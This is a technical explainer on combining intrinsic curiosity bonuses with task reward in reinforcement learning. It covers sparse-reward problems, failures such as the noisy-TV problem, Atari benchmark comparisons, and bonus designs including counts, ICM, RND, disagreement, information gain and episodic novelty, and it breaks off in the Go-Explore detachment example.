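# Failure modes of combining intrinsic curiosity bonuses with task reward

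## Why a curiosity bonus is added to task reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The name comes from experiments on animals, where psychologists say that an event reinforces a response if it makes the animal more likely to repeat it (Barto, 2012, *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*). A curiosity bonus is extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it meets something new, surprising or informative. Designers add this bonus to the task reward, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve, because task reward can be so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Many papers call the task reward "extrinsic" and the bonus "intrinsic reward" or "exploration bonus".

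### A maze with one reward

*Planning, Learning & Acting* (2019), a university course worksheet, reproduces a textbook maze of 47 squares with a start and an exit. Each square is a state, a description of the agent's situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. In every state the agent has four actions (up, down, left and right), and each moves it to the neighbouring square unless a wall is in the way. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. After reaching the exit, the agent returns to the start and begins a new attempt, or episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

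The discount factor, γ, makes a short route better than a long one. It is a number below 1, and a reward that arrives on the k-th step from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards after this reduction. With γ at 0.95, as in the worksheet, an exit 14 steps away is worth about 0.51 and an exit 100 steps away about 0.006.

The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Under the best policy, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square behind it 0.95, the one behind that 0.9025, and so on back to the start. An agent with the correct values can find the exit without a map by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

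Learning the maze therefore means learning the values, which spread backwards from the exit. In the worksheet's experiment, all the estimates started at zero, so the agent had no reason to prefer one square to another and wandered at random for about 1,700 steps before it first reached the exit. After that, a simple learner came close to the best route in about 25 episodes, and an agent that also replayed 50 remembered moves for every real one needed only three. Replay didn't help in the first episode because the agent's memory held no reward to learn from.

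A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is a sparse reward. The hard part is finding it once.

### Why random actions rarely get there

In a small maze, 1,700 steps take almost no time, and the agent can always turn round after a mistake. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem called Deep Sea, in which the agent cannot turn back. It starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns, and every move takes it down one row and either left or right. The agent can open a chest in the bottom right corner only by moving right at all N steps, so a single move left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode.

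In a Deep Sea grid with N rows, an agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N per episode, so it needs 2^N episodes on average to open it once. That is 1,024 episodes for 10 rows and about 10^15 for 50. Deep Sea is still used as a test; *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) includes the ten-row version and gives the same formula.

Most practical systems explore slightly less randomly. The usual method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. This doesn't help in Deep Sea, because each step towards the chest incurs a small penalty (0.01/N), so the action that looks best is the wrong one. *EUBRL* (2025) also states that such strategies may need exponentially many episodes to learn anything meaningful.

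Yet Deep Sea is an easy problem. The only complication is that the agent doesn't know at first which of its two buttons means "right" in each square. If it presses the correct button wherever it knows it, and guesses elsewhere, it learns what is in the chest after (N+1)/2 episodes on average and never needs more than N. For 50 rows, the average is about 25 episodes instead of a quadrillion.

Curiosity about only the next action is not enough either. Suppose the agent takes a penalized action only when it will learn something from that action itself. Once it has learned what both buttons do in the first square, moving right from there brings a penalty and no immediate information, so the agent stops doing it and never sees the chest. Osband and colleagues call this myopic exploration. They call the remedy deep exploration, in which the agent accepts several uninformative steps to reach an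 informative one. Adding a curiosity bonus to the reward is one way to get deep exploration, because the value function carries a distant bonus back to the states that lead there, just as it does a distant reward.

The same difficulty occurs in less artificial settings. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a three-dimensional maze from the video game Doom. The maze had nine rooms, the agent received a single reward of 1 for finding a vest, and each episode was limited to 2,100 steps. Even the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, and the agent has only the screen images to guide it. Pathak and colleagues expected agents to find such rewards by chance only in the simplest environments.

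### The mixed objective

With a bonus, the agent's training maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + λ bₜ) ]

where π is the policy, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, rₜ is the task reward at step t, bₜ is the curiosity bonus at that step, and λ is the bonus weight. This is the mixed objective. If λ is zero it is the ordinary return. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give another way to read it: the designer wants as much task reward as possible, provided the agent also collects at least a certain amount of bonus. The weight is then something like an exchange rate between the two.

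Suppose the bonus in the 47-square maze is 1 on the first visit to a square and shrinks with each later visit, and λ is 0.1. An unvisited square three moves away then adds 0.1 × 0.95², or about 0.09, to the value of heading towards it. The often-visited squares around the start add much less, so the agent moves outwards and eventually finds the exit. After that, the exit's reward of 1 outweighs the remaining bonuses. If the bonuses keep shrinking, the mixed objective ends up close to the task reward alone.

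Adding a curiosity bonus to task reward works as intended only if the bonus fades and its weight, λ, is sensible. The bonus also makes learning harder in one respect, because it changes as the agent gains experience. Osband and colleagues object that with bonuses based on visit counts there is "no single target function to learn", because the agent's own choices generate the counts.

A curiosity bonus can be added without changing the learning algorithm. The algorithm receives one number at each step, and in Barto's account it works the same way whether that number comes from inside or outside the agent. Designers normally reward only the goal, since an agent that earns points for capturing chess pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A curiosity bonus deliberately breaks this rule by rewarding a means of finding the goal. Problems arise because the algorithm receives only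 the sum of the two rewards, which doesn't distinguish the means from the goal.

### What a bonus can measure

A novelty bonus is high in states the agent has rarely or never visited. A prediction-error bonus is high when the agent's model of its surroundings predicted the next observation badly. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Learning progress is the fall in the model's prediction error over training.

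These measures often agree. For example, an unexplored corridor would score well on all of them. They sometimes disagree because a prediction can fail for two different reasons.

Reducible uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty in most of the literature, comes from a lack of data, and more experience removes it. For example, an agent with an unread map of a maze doesn't know whether the left-hand corridor leads to the exit, but it could find out by reading the map.

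An agent tossing a fair coin may not know at first that the coin is fair. This uncertainty is reducible, since a thousand tosses will mostly resolve it, but the agent will still be no better at predicting the next toss. The remaining uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the world. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, even after a million tosses. A bonus equal to this error never fades, while information gain and learning progress both fall towards zero if the agent measures them accurately.

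Caron and colleagues see this confusion of the two kinds of uncertainty as a drawback of several popular bonuses, which may not shrink as the agent learns about its environment.

### From 1991 to the Atari games

The problem has existed since the method was introduced. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published two proposals for curious agents. The first rewarded the agent whenever its model's predictions were wrong. As the model improved, its errors would shrink, and the agent would get "bored", as he put it, and turn to something it could not yet predict.

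The second proposal was meant to fix a flaw in the first. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that in a partly random world the agent would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep collecting reward there, although its model could not improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's reliability instead. The algorithm added this reward to any external reward, which amounts to a λ of 1. He tested it in a world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly fixed, and the model's error on the fixed part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment did not measure success at any task other than model-building, so it leaves open how well the sum of the two rewards works.

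Researchers are still refining the second idea. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) argue in *Curiosity-Critic* that its estimate of improvement is noisy because improvement is measured from a single observation before and after one training step. They train a separate network to estimate how much of the error is irreducible, and subtract that estimate.

Barto mentions two other approaches. Richard Sutton introduced an "exploration bonus", also in 1991. In 2004 and 2005, Barto and his colleagues combined such rewards with methods for learning reusable multi-step skills. They took the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology, where it means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

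For a long time, little of this work reached the best-known systems, most of which kept using ε-greedy or similar methods. That changed with the Atari video games, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to get through rooms full of traps with very few points along the way. Most published agents averaged close to zero points. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) added a novelty bonus based on an estimate of how often the agent had seen something like the current screen. Within 50 million frames, their agent had learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

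The result was striking, but the test conditions favoured the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues picked five games out of 60 because ε-greedy explores them badly, and they chose the bonus weight, 0.05, by trying several values. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player also has to keep reaching new rooms to score points, so seeking novelty largely helps with the task.

The following year, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with a prediction-error bonus and no reward from the game, and the agent got through a good part of the first level. Random network distillation (RND) followed in 2018. Its bonus is the error one neural network makes in predicting the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. Bhaskara and Wang still use RND as a baseline.

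### How the sum can go wrong

Suppose the maze contains a screen showing random static, and standing in front of it yields an average curiosity bonus of 1 at every step, forever. With a bonus weight λ of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, staying there is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, while the exit is never worth more than 1. An agent that learns to stand and watch the screen has therefore learned the best policy under the mixed objective.

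Reducing the bonus weight λ helps to a limited extent. With λ at 0.02, the screen is worth 0.4, which is less than the 0.51 of an exit 14 steps away, so the agent leaves. But if the designer then raises γ to 0.99 to give distant rewards more weight, the screen is worth 2 again and the agent stays.

The attraction to noise in this example is called the noisy-TV problem, and it is the best-known failure of curiosity bonuses. An agent can also neglect its task for things that are new and learnable but irrelevant, or find a way to produce the bonus at will without exploring. A bonus weight that works in one task can be far too large or too small in another. Training can also converge on a policy that is best for the mixed objective but wrong for the task. Caron and colleagues expect this to be a risk whenever the bonus persists.

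## Deciding whether the task needs a bonus

A curiosity bonus exposes the agent to all these failures, so it is worth adding only if the agent can't find its task reward without one. The direct test is to train the agent on task reward alone, using several random seeds, and count the episodes in which it reaches any reward.

### Training without a bonus first

If no episode has reached a reward, the policy has hardly changed, so each episode had roughly the same chance of success. After n such episodes, that chance is probably below 3/n, because a higher chance would produce at least one success in at least 95% of runs of n episodes. After 3,000 failures, it is probably below about 1 in 1,000. In the ten-row Deep Sea grid, random moves would open the chest about three times in 3,000 episodes, which may be enough to learn from.

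*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, in the room farthest from the start. The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It did not find the goal in any trial with task reward alone, but typically ended up reaching it every time when a prediction-error bonus was added.

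In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents with and without bonuses in computer-generated mazes. In one fixed maze, the agent without a bonus scored zero, and several bonuses helped, especially when the agent estimated the value of the bonus and the value of the task reward separately. When the maze varied between episodes among 200 variants, the agent without a bonus reached the goal half the time, because the goal was close to the start in some variants. The bonuses did not significantly improve that result.

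Between these extremes, the choice of bonus matters a lot. In a grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, Yuan and colleagues measured an average return of 0.37 without a bonus. RND and ICM, the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues, raised it to 0.6, while RIDE, which rewards large changes between consecutive observations, lowered it to 0.12. Earlier implementations of RND and ICM had scored zero on the same task, so a bonus may fail because it is poorly implemented.

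### The Atari benchmark

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019). It compared agents that differed only in their exploration method. All of them used Rainbow, a learning algorithm that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier method for learning Atari games from screen images. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, and the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

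The baseline was ε-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The other agents added a bonus to ε-greedy, either RND, ICM, or the novelty bonus of Bellemare and colleagues, which estimates visit counts from a statistical model of the screen. Another agent used NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues followed the usual practice of tuning each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, and kept those settings for the other games.

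*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games and a second statistical model for the counts. These are some of the final scores, averaged over five runs, where CTS and PixelCNN are the two models.

| Game | ε-greedy | Counts (CTS) | Counts (PixelCNN) | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
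| *Hard to explore* | | | | | | |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| *Easy to explore* | | | | | | |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
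| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses made a huge difference. In five of the other six hard games, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, and in *Gravitar* ε-greedy scored much higher. The CTS counts did worse than ε-greedy in every easy game except *Seaquest*. RND and ICM roughly matched ε-greedy in the easy games but didn't beat it, though RND's final scores in *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders* were about a quarter lower than ε-greedy's.

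Over all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much damage in others, some of it severe. RND scored 2,675 in *Chopper Command*, where ε-greedy scored 12,578. In *Enduro*, ICM averaged 1,683 points after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million, while ε-greedy stayed above 2,100. NoisyNets was the only method to improve on ε-greedy across the whole set.

Ali Taïga and colleagues continued some runs with bonuses to a billion frames, but in the hard games the extra training helped only RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most other scores levelled off, and some fell.

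### Why tuning on one game misled the field

Because *Montezuma's Revenge* rewards reaching new rooms, tuning on it favours settings that make the agent explore a great deal, which can lower scores in other games. This is only part of the explanation, because the bonuses themselves also seem to suit *Montezuma's Revenge* unusually well. When Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games, the best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001 and the best weight for RND stayed the same. Scores improved in the games they tuned on, but not in other easy games.

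Published comparisons had also varied more than the bonus. The first count-based result used 100 million frames, while RND's headline result used 1.97 billion and a different learning algorithm. With the same algorithm and amount of data, the older bonus did as well as RND, although the benchmark left out some other techniques from the RND paper that had contributed to RND's score. Much of the apparent improvement in bonuses probably came from other changes to the agents.

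The list of hard games was also out of date. Bellemare and colleagues had called these games hard because DQN with ε-greedy couldn't learn them, but Rainbow with ε-greedy often could. One possible reason is that Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from rare rewards. Whether a task needs a bonus depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, so the test is worth repeating after changing the algorithm.

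Bonuses can also help outside *Montezuma's Revenge*. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that exploration methods are arguably overfitted to that game. But an agent with their count-based bonus outperformed one without a bonus on a set of eight control tasks with sparse rewards, and the gains were largest on the hardest tasks.

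Selecting on more environments helps only to the extent that they resemble the real task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an automated search for a good combination of four generic drives. The winning combination beat PPO without a bonus on a task outside the search, but it did worse than no bonus when the environment also had a reset action, which the search had never included.

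### What curiosity does on its own

Burda and colleagues also trained agents with no task reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, two-player *Pong* and two mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents, and they hid the signal that an episode had ended because it reveals part of the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive will get a high score.

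A network reduced each screen to a short list of features, and the bonus was the error in predicting the next screen's features. When the network learned its features by predicting which action had led from one screen to the next, the agents collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. With a random, fixed network, they did so in 70%.

A random agent is a weak baseline, but some of the agents performed far better than it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one discovered 11 levels. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball destroys them, so an agent looking for unpredictable screens also scores points. It avoids dying too, because death returns it to an opening screen it can already predict.

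In other games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. In *Pong*, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win, so the rallies kept getting longer while the score levelled off.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in many games because designers introduce new places and challenges as players progress, so novelty and points tend to occur together. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and didn't test it, for example by moving the points to familiar places.

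Researchers have since chosen test environments partly for this property. Yuan and colleagues used *Super Mario Bros.* because exploring well in it correlates strongly with doing well. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that in the survival game *Craftax-Classic*, an agent given a new bonus, C-TeC, and no task reward unlocked more achievements than agents using RND, ICM or random play. But the achievements count the abilities and useful objects an agent has discovered, which is already close to measuring novelty.

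Many practical tasks don't require an agent to seek novelty. A controller that holds a furnace at a constant temperature succeeds when nothing surprising happens, and a robot that inspects identical welds should keep looking at welds. Success with curiosity in video games is no reason to expect a bonus to help with either task. A bonus could easily do harm, just as a TV with randomly changing channels drastically slowed learning in the nine-room maze.

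### Whether the pattern holds with current agents

Newer comparisons mostly agree with the Atari benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran PPO with seven different bonuses on five Atari games, with three runs each. Adding a bonus raised the score in 11 of the 35 comparisons. In *Gravitar*, all seven bonuses lowered the score, from 1,060 to between 130 and 836. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, only RND raised the score, from 43 to 160. Yuan and colleagues concluded that bonuses generally help in games that are hard to explore, which is a generous reading of these results.

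*Seaquest* is an exception. An agent can score points in it without a bonus, yet five of the seven bonuses improved the score, the best from 942 to 8,691. Counting rewards would have wrongly suggested that a bonus wouldn't help. Another useful check is whether the score levels off far below what people or other agents achieve. Even if it does, a bonus may not be the best remedy. In the earlier benchmark, Rainbow with ε-greedy averaged about 9,600 after about the same number of frames.

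A bonus can hinder learning even when rewards are frequent. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that RND, ICM and a third bonus could all do so in an environment with dense rewards.

The main evidence on the other side comes from agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. In *Simulus*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent with a bonus for situations in which four copies of its prediction network disagreed. The bonus improved performance even with only 100,000 steps of real experience per Atari game, which might seem too few to use any on exploration for its own sake. A likely reason is that the bonus also leads the agent to data that improve the model, on which all its practice depends. The agent also learns where to find those data by practising inside the model, without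 using real steps on the search.

Whether a bonus helps also depends on what the agent is rewarded for, not just how often rewards arrive. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used a grid with an invisible path, where every step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember the path it has found so far. They kept the grid the same and varied what the agent was rewarded for. The success rates below are for an agent with one type of memory network, RetNet, with and without E3B, a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode.

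| Task reward | No bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% |
| Also for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Also for re-entering familiar squares | 7% | 55% |
| Goal reward, minus a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% |

Rewards for progress and rewards for familiar squares were about equally frequent, but the agent learned the path, and so didn't need the bonus, only when it was rewarded for progress. A designer who counted rewards would have found plenty in both cases, so it is better to count completed tasks.

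The penalty didn't change which policy was best, but it taught the agent to stay on squares it knew to be safe. The bonus got the agent moving again. It helped agents with weaker memory much less. With a standard network called a GRU, success in the goal-only version rose from 14% to just 18%. In a separate task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence that arrived on a fixed schedule, the bonus made practically no difference to any network, because the agent had nothing to search for.

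If an agent does explore too little, some remedies, such as NoisyNets, also leave the reward unchanged. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas et al., 2026) proposes another, which scores a policy by the best result of several tries instead of the average. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent assigns probability 0.75 to the right-hand button being the rewarding one. With one try, it should always press the right-hand button. If the better of two tries counts, it should explore even without a bonus, pressing that button only 75% of the time, which raises the expected result from 0.75 to about 0.81.

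On a set of simplified Atari games, this method beat PPO with a bonus for varied actions, and in the larger game *Craftax* it was competitive with a carefully tuned version of PPO with that bonus. But it relies on differences between the returns the agent expects from different actions, so it probably can't replace a curiosity bonus in a maze where the agent has never found a reward and all its estimates are still zero.

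## Choosing what the bonus measures

If an agent can't find its task reward without help, the designer has to decide what the bonus should measure. Most of the established options date from 2016 to 2020, and researchers still use them. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, for example, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 methods, including ICM and RND, to see which best reproduced the behaviour of real flies.

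Suppose an agent has visited a hallway 100 times and a side room 4 times. Most measures give a higher bonus in the side room, but the size of the difference and the reason for it vary by measure.

### Visit counts

The simplest novelty bonus is

b = 1/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The hallway's bonus is 1/√100 = 0.1 and the side room's is 1/√4 = 0.5. The agent only has to store one number per state. The bonus fades slowly, since halving it takes four times as many visits.

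The bonus uses a square root because the average of n noisy measurements has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the typical error in the agent's estimates. A bonus of 1/n would shrink faster, to 0.01 in the hallway and 0.25 in the side room. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that a bonus that shrinks this fast can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whatever its weight, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

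Counting visits fails when states hardly ever repeat. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers. Even if the agent divided each number into only ten ranges, its table of counts would need 10^26 entries.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen it once more. If the model simply kept counts, ρ would be N/T and ρ′ would be (N+1)/(T+1), where N is the screen's count and T the total. Solving these two equations for N gives

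N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If 4 of the agent's 200 observations are of the side room, ρ is 0.02, ρ′ is 5/201 or about 0.0249, and the formula correctly returns 4. Unlike a table of counts, a good density model also gives a positive count to a new room that looks like the hallway.

Pseudo-counts can be far from the true counts. In the Atari game *Freeway*, Bellemare and colleagues found that they were only a fraction of the true counts, though they ranked common and rare events correctly. Lobel and colleagues compared several bonuses with true counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw as images. A bonus based on the density model PixelCNN was the same after 1 visit as after 25, when it should have fallen from 1 to 0.2. Density models also limit how they can be trained. For example, the model has to learn from each visit exactly once, which rules out the usual training in batches.

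In Lobel and colleagues' own method, the agent flips a coin each time it visits a state and records +1 or −1. After n visits, the square of the flips' average has an expected value of 1/n, which is 1/4 for the side room and 1/100 for the hallway. A network trained to predict the flips from the screen can do no better than output their average, so the agent can estimate the count from the size of that output. In the grid, the resulting bonuses were close to the true ones.

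### Prediction errors

ICM, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues, rewards the agent for transitions it can't yet predict. It has three steps:

1. An inverse model learns a short list of features, φ(s), for each observation s by predicting which action led from one observation to the next.
2. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the features of the next observation.
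3. The bonus is b = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features of the next observation, s′.

The inverse model is meant to filter the observation. Leaves moving in the wind, for example, don't help predict which action the agent took, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. The method requires training both the inverse model and the forward model alongside the policy.

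The ICM bonus fades once the agent can predict the effects of its actions, however many visits that takes. After 100 visits, the prediction error in the hallway is probably close to zero. But if the side room looks and works like the hallway, the forward model may predict it well from the start, and the bonus there will be small too. The bonus can also stay large after many visits. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys' movements aren't inherently random, but they are so hard to predict that the robot might keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else.

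RND avoids predicting the future altogether. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the fixed random network f turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and the second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The bonus is

b = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

This works because a network's errors are usually smaller on inputs that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that other digit f̂ was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

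RND should therefore give the side room a higher bonus than the hallway, but its formula doesn't determine how much higher. In Lobel and colleagues' grid, RND followed the true counts better than PixelCNN did, but with a lot of scatter, and at high counts its bonus fell faster than 1/√n. Its main attraction is that the bonus takes little compute, just one pass through the networks. The bonus also doesn't depend on how the agent reached an observation, so trying a new action in a familiar room adds no bonus unless the result looks new.

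Burda and colleagues attribute prediction error to too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. RND is meant to rule out randomness and lack of capacity, because its target network f always gives the same output for the same input and its predictor f̂ can be large enough to match f. Imperfect training can still keep the error high.

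### Disagreement and information gain

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

b = average over i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i for action a in state s, and f̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the models predict a single number, such as the position of a ball. In the side room they might predict 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7, which gives a bonus of 3.6. In the hallway they might predict 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, which gives 0.004. The bonus fades once all the models have enough data to agree, even if the outcome itself is random.

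A bonus based on disagreement between models should measure the variance of their predictions, not of their errors. If the ball is at 5, a model that predicts 3 and a model that predicts 7 are both off by 2, so the size of their errors has zero variance even though they disagree. In Atari games, a bonus based on the variance of the errors did significantly worse than one based on the variance of the predictions.

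The agent can also compute the disagreement before it acts, because the formula doesn't include the real next observation. Measuring disagreement requires several models instead of one, but they can be small if the agent already has a good model of its environment. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of autonomous driving, adds lightweight predictors to such a model and compares this approach with ICM and RND in the same system.

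Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs directly. In VIME, the agent has a probability distribution over the possible settings θ of its forward model, and the bonus is

b = D_KL[ p(θ | after the transition) ‖ p(θ | before it) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical.

Suppose the agent estimates one quantity in each room, such as the temperature, from one noisy reading per visit. With normally distributed noise and no prior knowledge, the expected information gain from the next reading after n visits is ½ ln((n+1)/n). That is about 0.112 in the side room and 0.005 in the hallway, a ratio of 22 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the count bonus.

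Caron and colleagues proved that information-gain bonuses shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works. This shrinking is the main argument for using these bonuses, but it may happen too quickly. In the example, the gain falls roughly as 1/(2n), so Kolter and Ng's result applies, and Bellemare and colleagues conclude that agents with such bonuses explore too little. However, Kolter and Ng's result is about guarantees and doesn't show that information gain performs badly in typical tasks. Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving a car out of a valley. VIME did far better than agents that explored only by adding noise to their actions, which almost never reached the goal.

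Calculating information gain takes a lot of computation. A neural network can't update its beliefs exactly, so Houthooft and colleagues use a Bayesian network, which stores a mean and a spread for every weight, and approximate how each new transition would change them. They then divide the result by the median of recent information gains. If all the gains shrink tenfold, this division cancels the change, so the average bonus needn't fade. They argue that this is harmless because once the model has learned everything, the gains no longer differ between states, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. But a designer who relies on the bonus disappearing should check its size after rescaling.

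### Novelty within an episode

An episodic bonus compares the current observation only with earlier ones from the same episode. The agent's first visit to the hallway in a new episode therefore earns as much as its first visit to the side room, even though it visited the hallway 100 times in earlier episodes. If it returns to the hallway a minute later, it earns little.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, measure novelty by distance. A network learns to judge whether the agent could get from one observation to another within a few steps. The agent applies it to the current observation and each one in its memory, and takes the 90th percentile of the scores as the similarity C, which lies between 0 and 1. The bonus is

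b = α(β − C)

where α sets the scale and β, usually 0.5 or 1, sets the level of similarity at which the bonus becomes zero. If the bonus is high enough, the agent adds the observation to its memory, which it wipes at the end of the episode. These comparisons take more work as the memory grows, so Savinov and colleagues limit its size.

This kind of bonus suits tasks in which the map changes every episode, since what was familiar in the last episode may be new in this one. In computer-generated mazes with very sparse rewards, Savinov and colleagues' agent reached the goal at least twice as often as an agent with ICM.

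*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) combines both kinds of novelty. Its episodic part is a pseudo-count bonus, 1/√n, where n is roughly the number of similar observations so far in the episode. The method multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on the RND error, so the side room would usually get a higher bonus than the hallway. As the RND error fades, the factor falls to 1, but the episodic part resets every episode and so never disappears.

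### When the features are wrong

All these measures depend on the features the agent uses to represent what it observes. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues argue that good features should be compact, contain everything important, and stay the same during training. None of the four types they compared clearly met all three conditions.

Raw pixels are a complete and fixed representation of the screen, but they include many irrelevant details. Prediction-error bonuses based on pixels did badly in all nine games in this comparison, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Such details can mislead a novelty bonus even when they are perfectly predictable. If the screen shows a clock counting up, no two screens in an episode are identical, so a bonus based on exact screen counts would treat every screen as new.

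Other features leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted ICM's features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But the inverse model only has to predict the agent's own action, and it can usually do that without information about the other car. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. An agent whose features leave out the car gets no bonus for discovering how the car behaves, even when the task depends on it.

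Fixed random features can also lose information, but they are stable and did surprisingly well. Inverse-model features scored higher than random features in only 55% of the Atari games, although they seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Random networks need inputs on a suitable scale. Otherwise, RND's fixed network can give nearly the same output for every observation, so f̂ has hardly anything to learn and the agent gets hardly any bonus. The RND agent therefore subtracts the running average from each input and divides by the standard deviation.

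### When the agent loses its way back

Even with good features, a bonus can run out in the wrong place. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this problem detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes:

1. The agent happens to enter the West maze and explores half of it, using up the bonus along the way.
2. A few random moves then take it into the East maze, where the bonus near the entrance is still high. It stays until it has explored the whole maze.
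3. The unexplored half of the West maze still offers a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the agent has forgotten the way.

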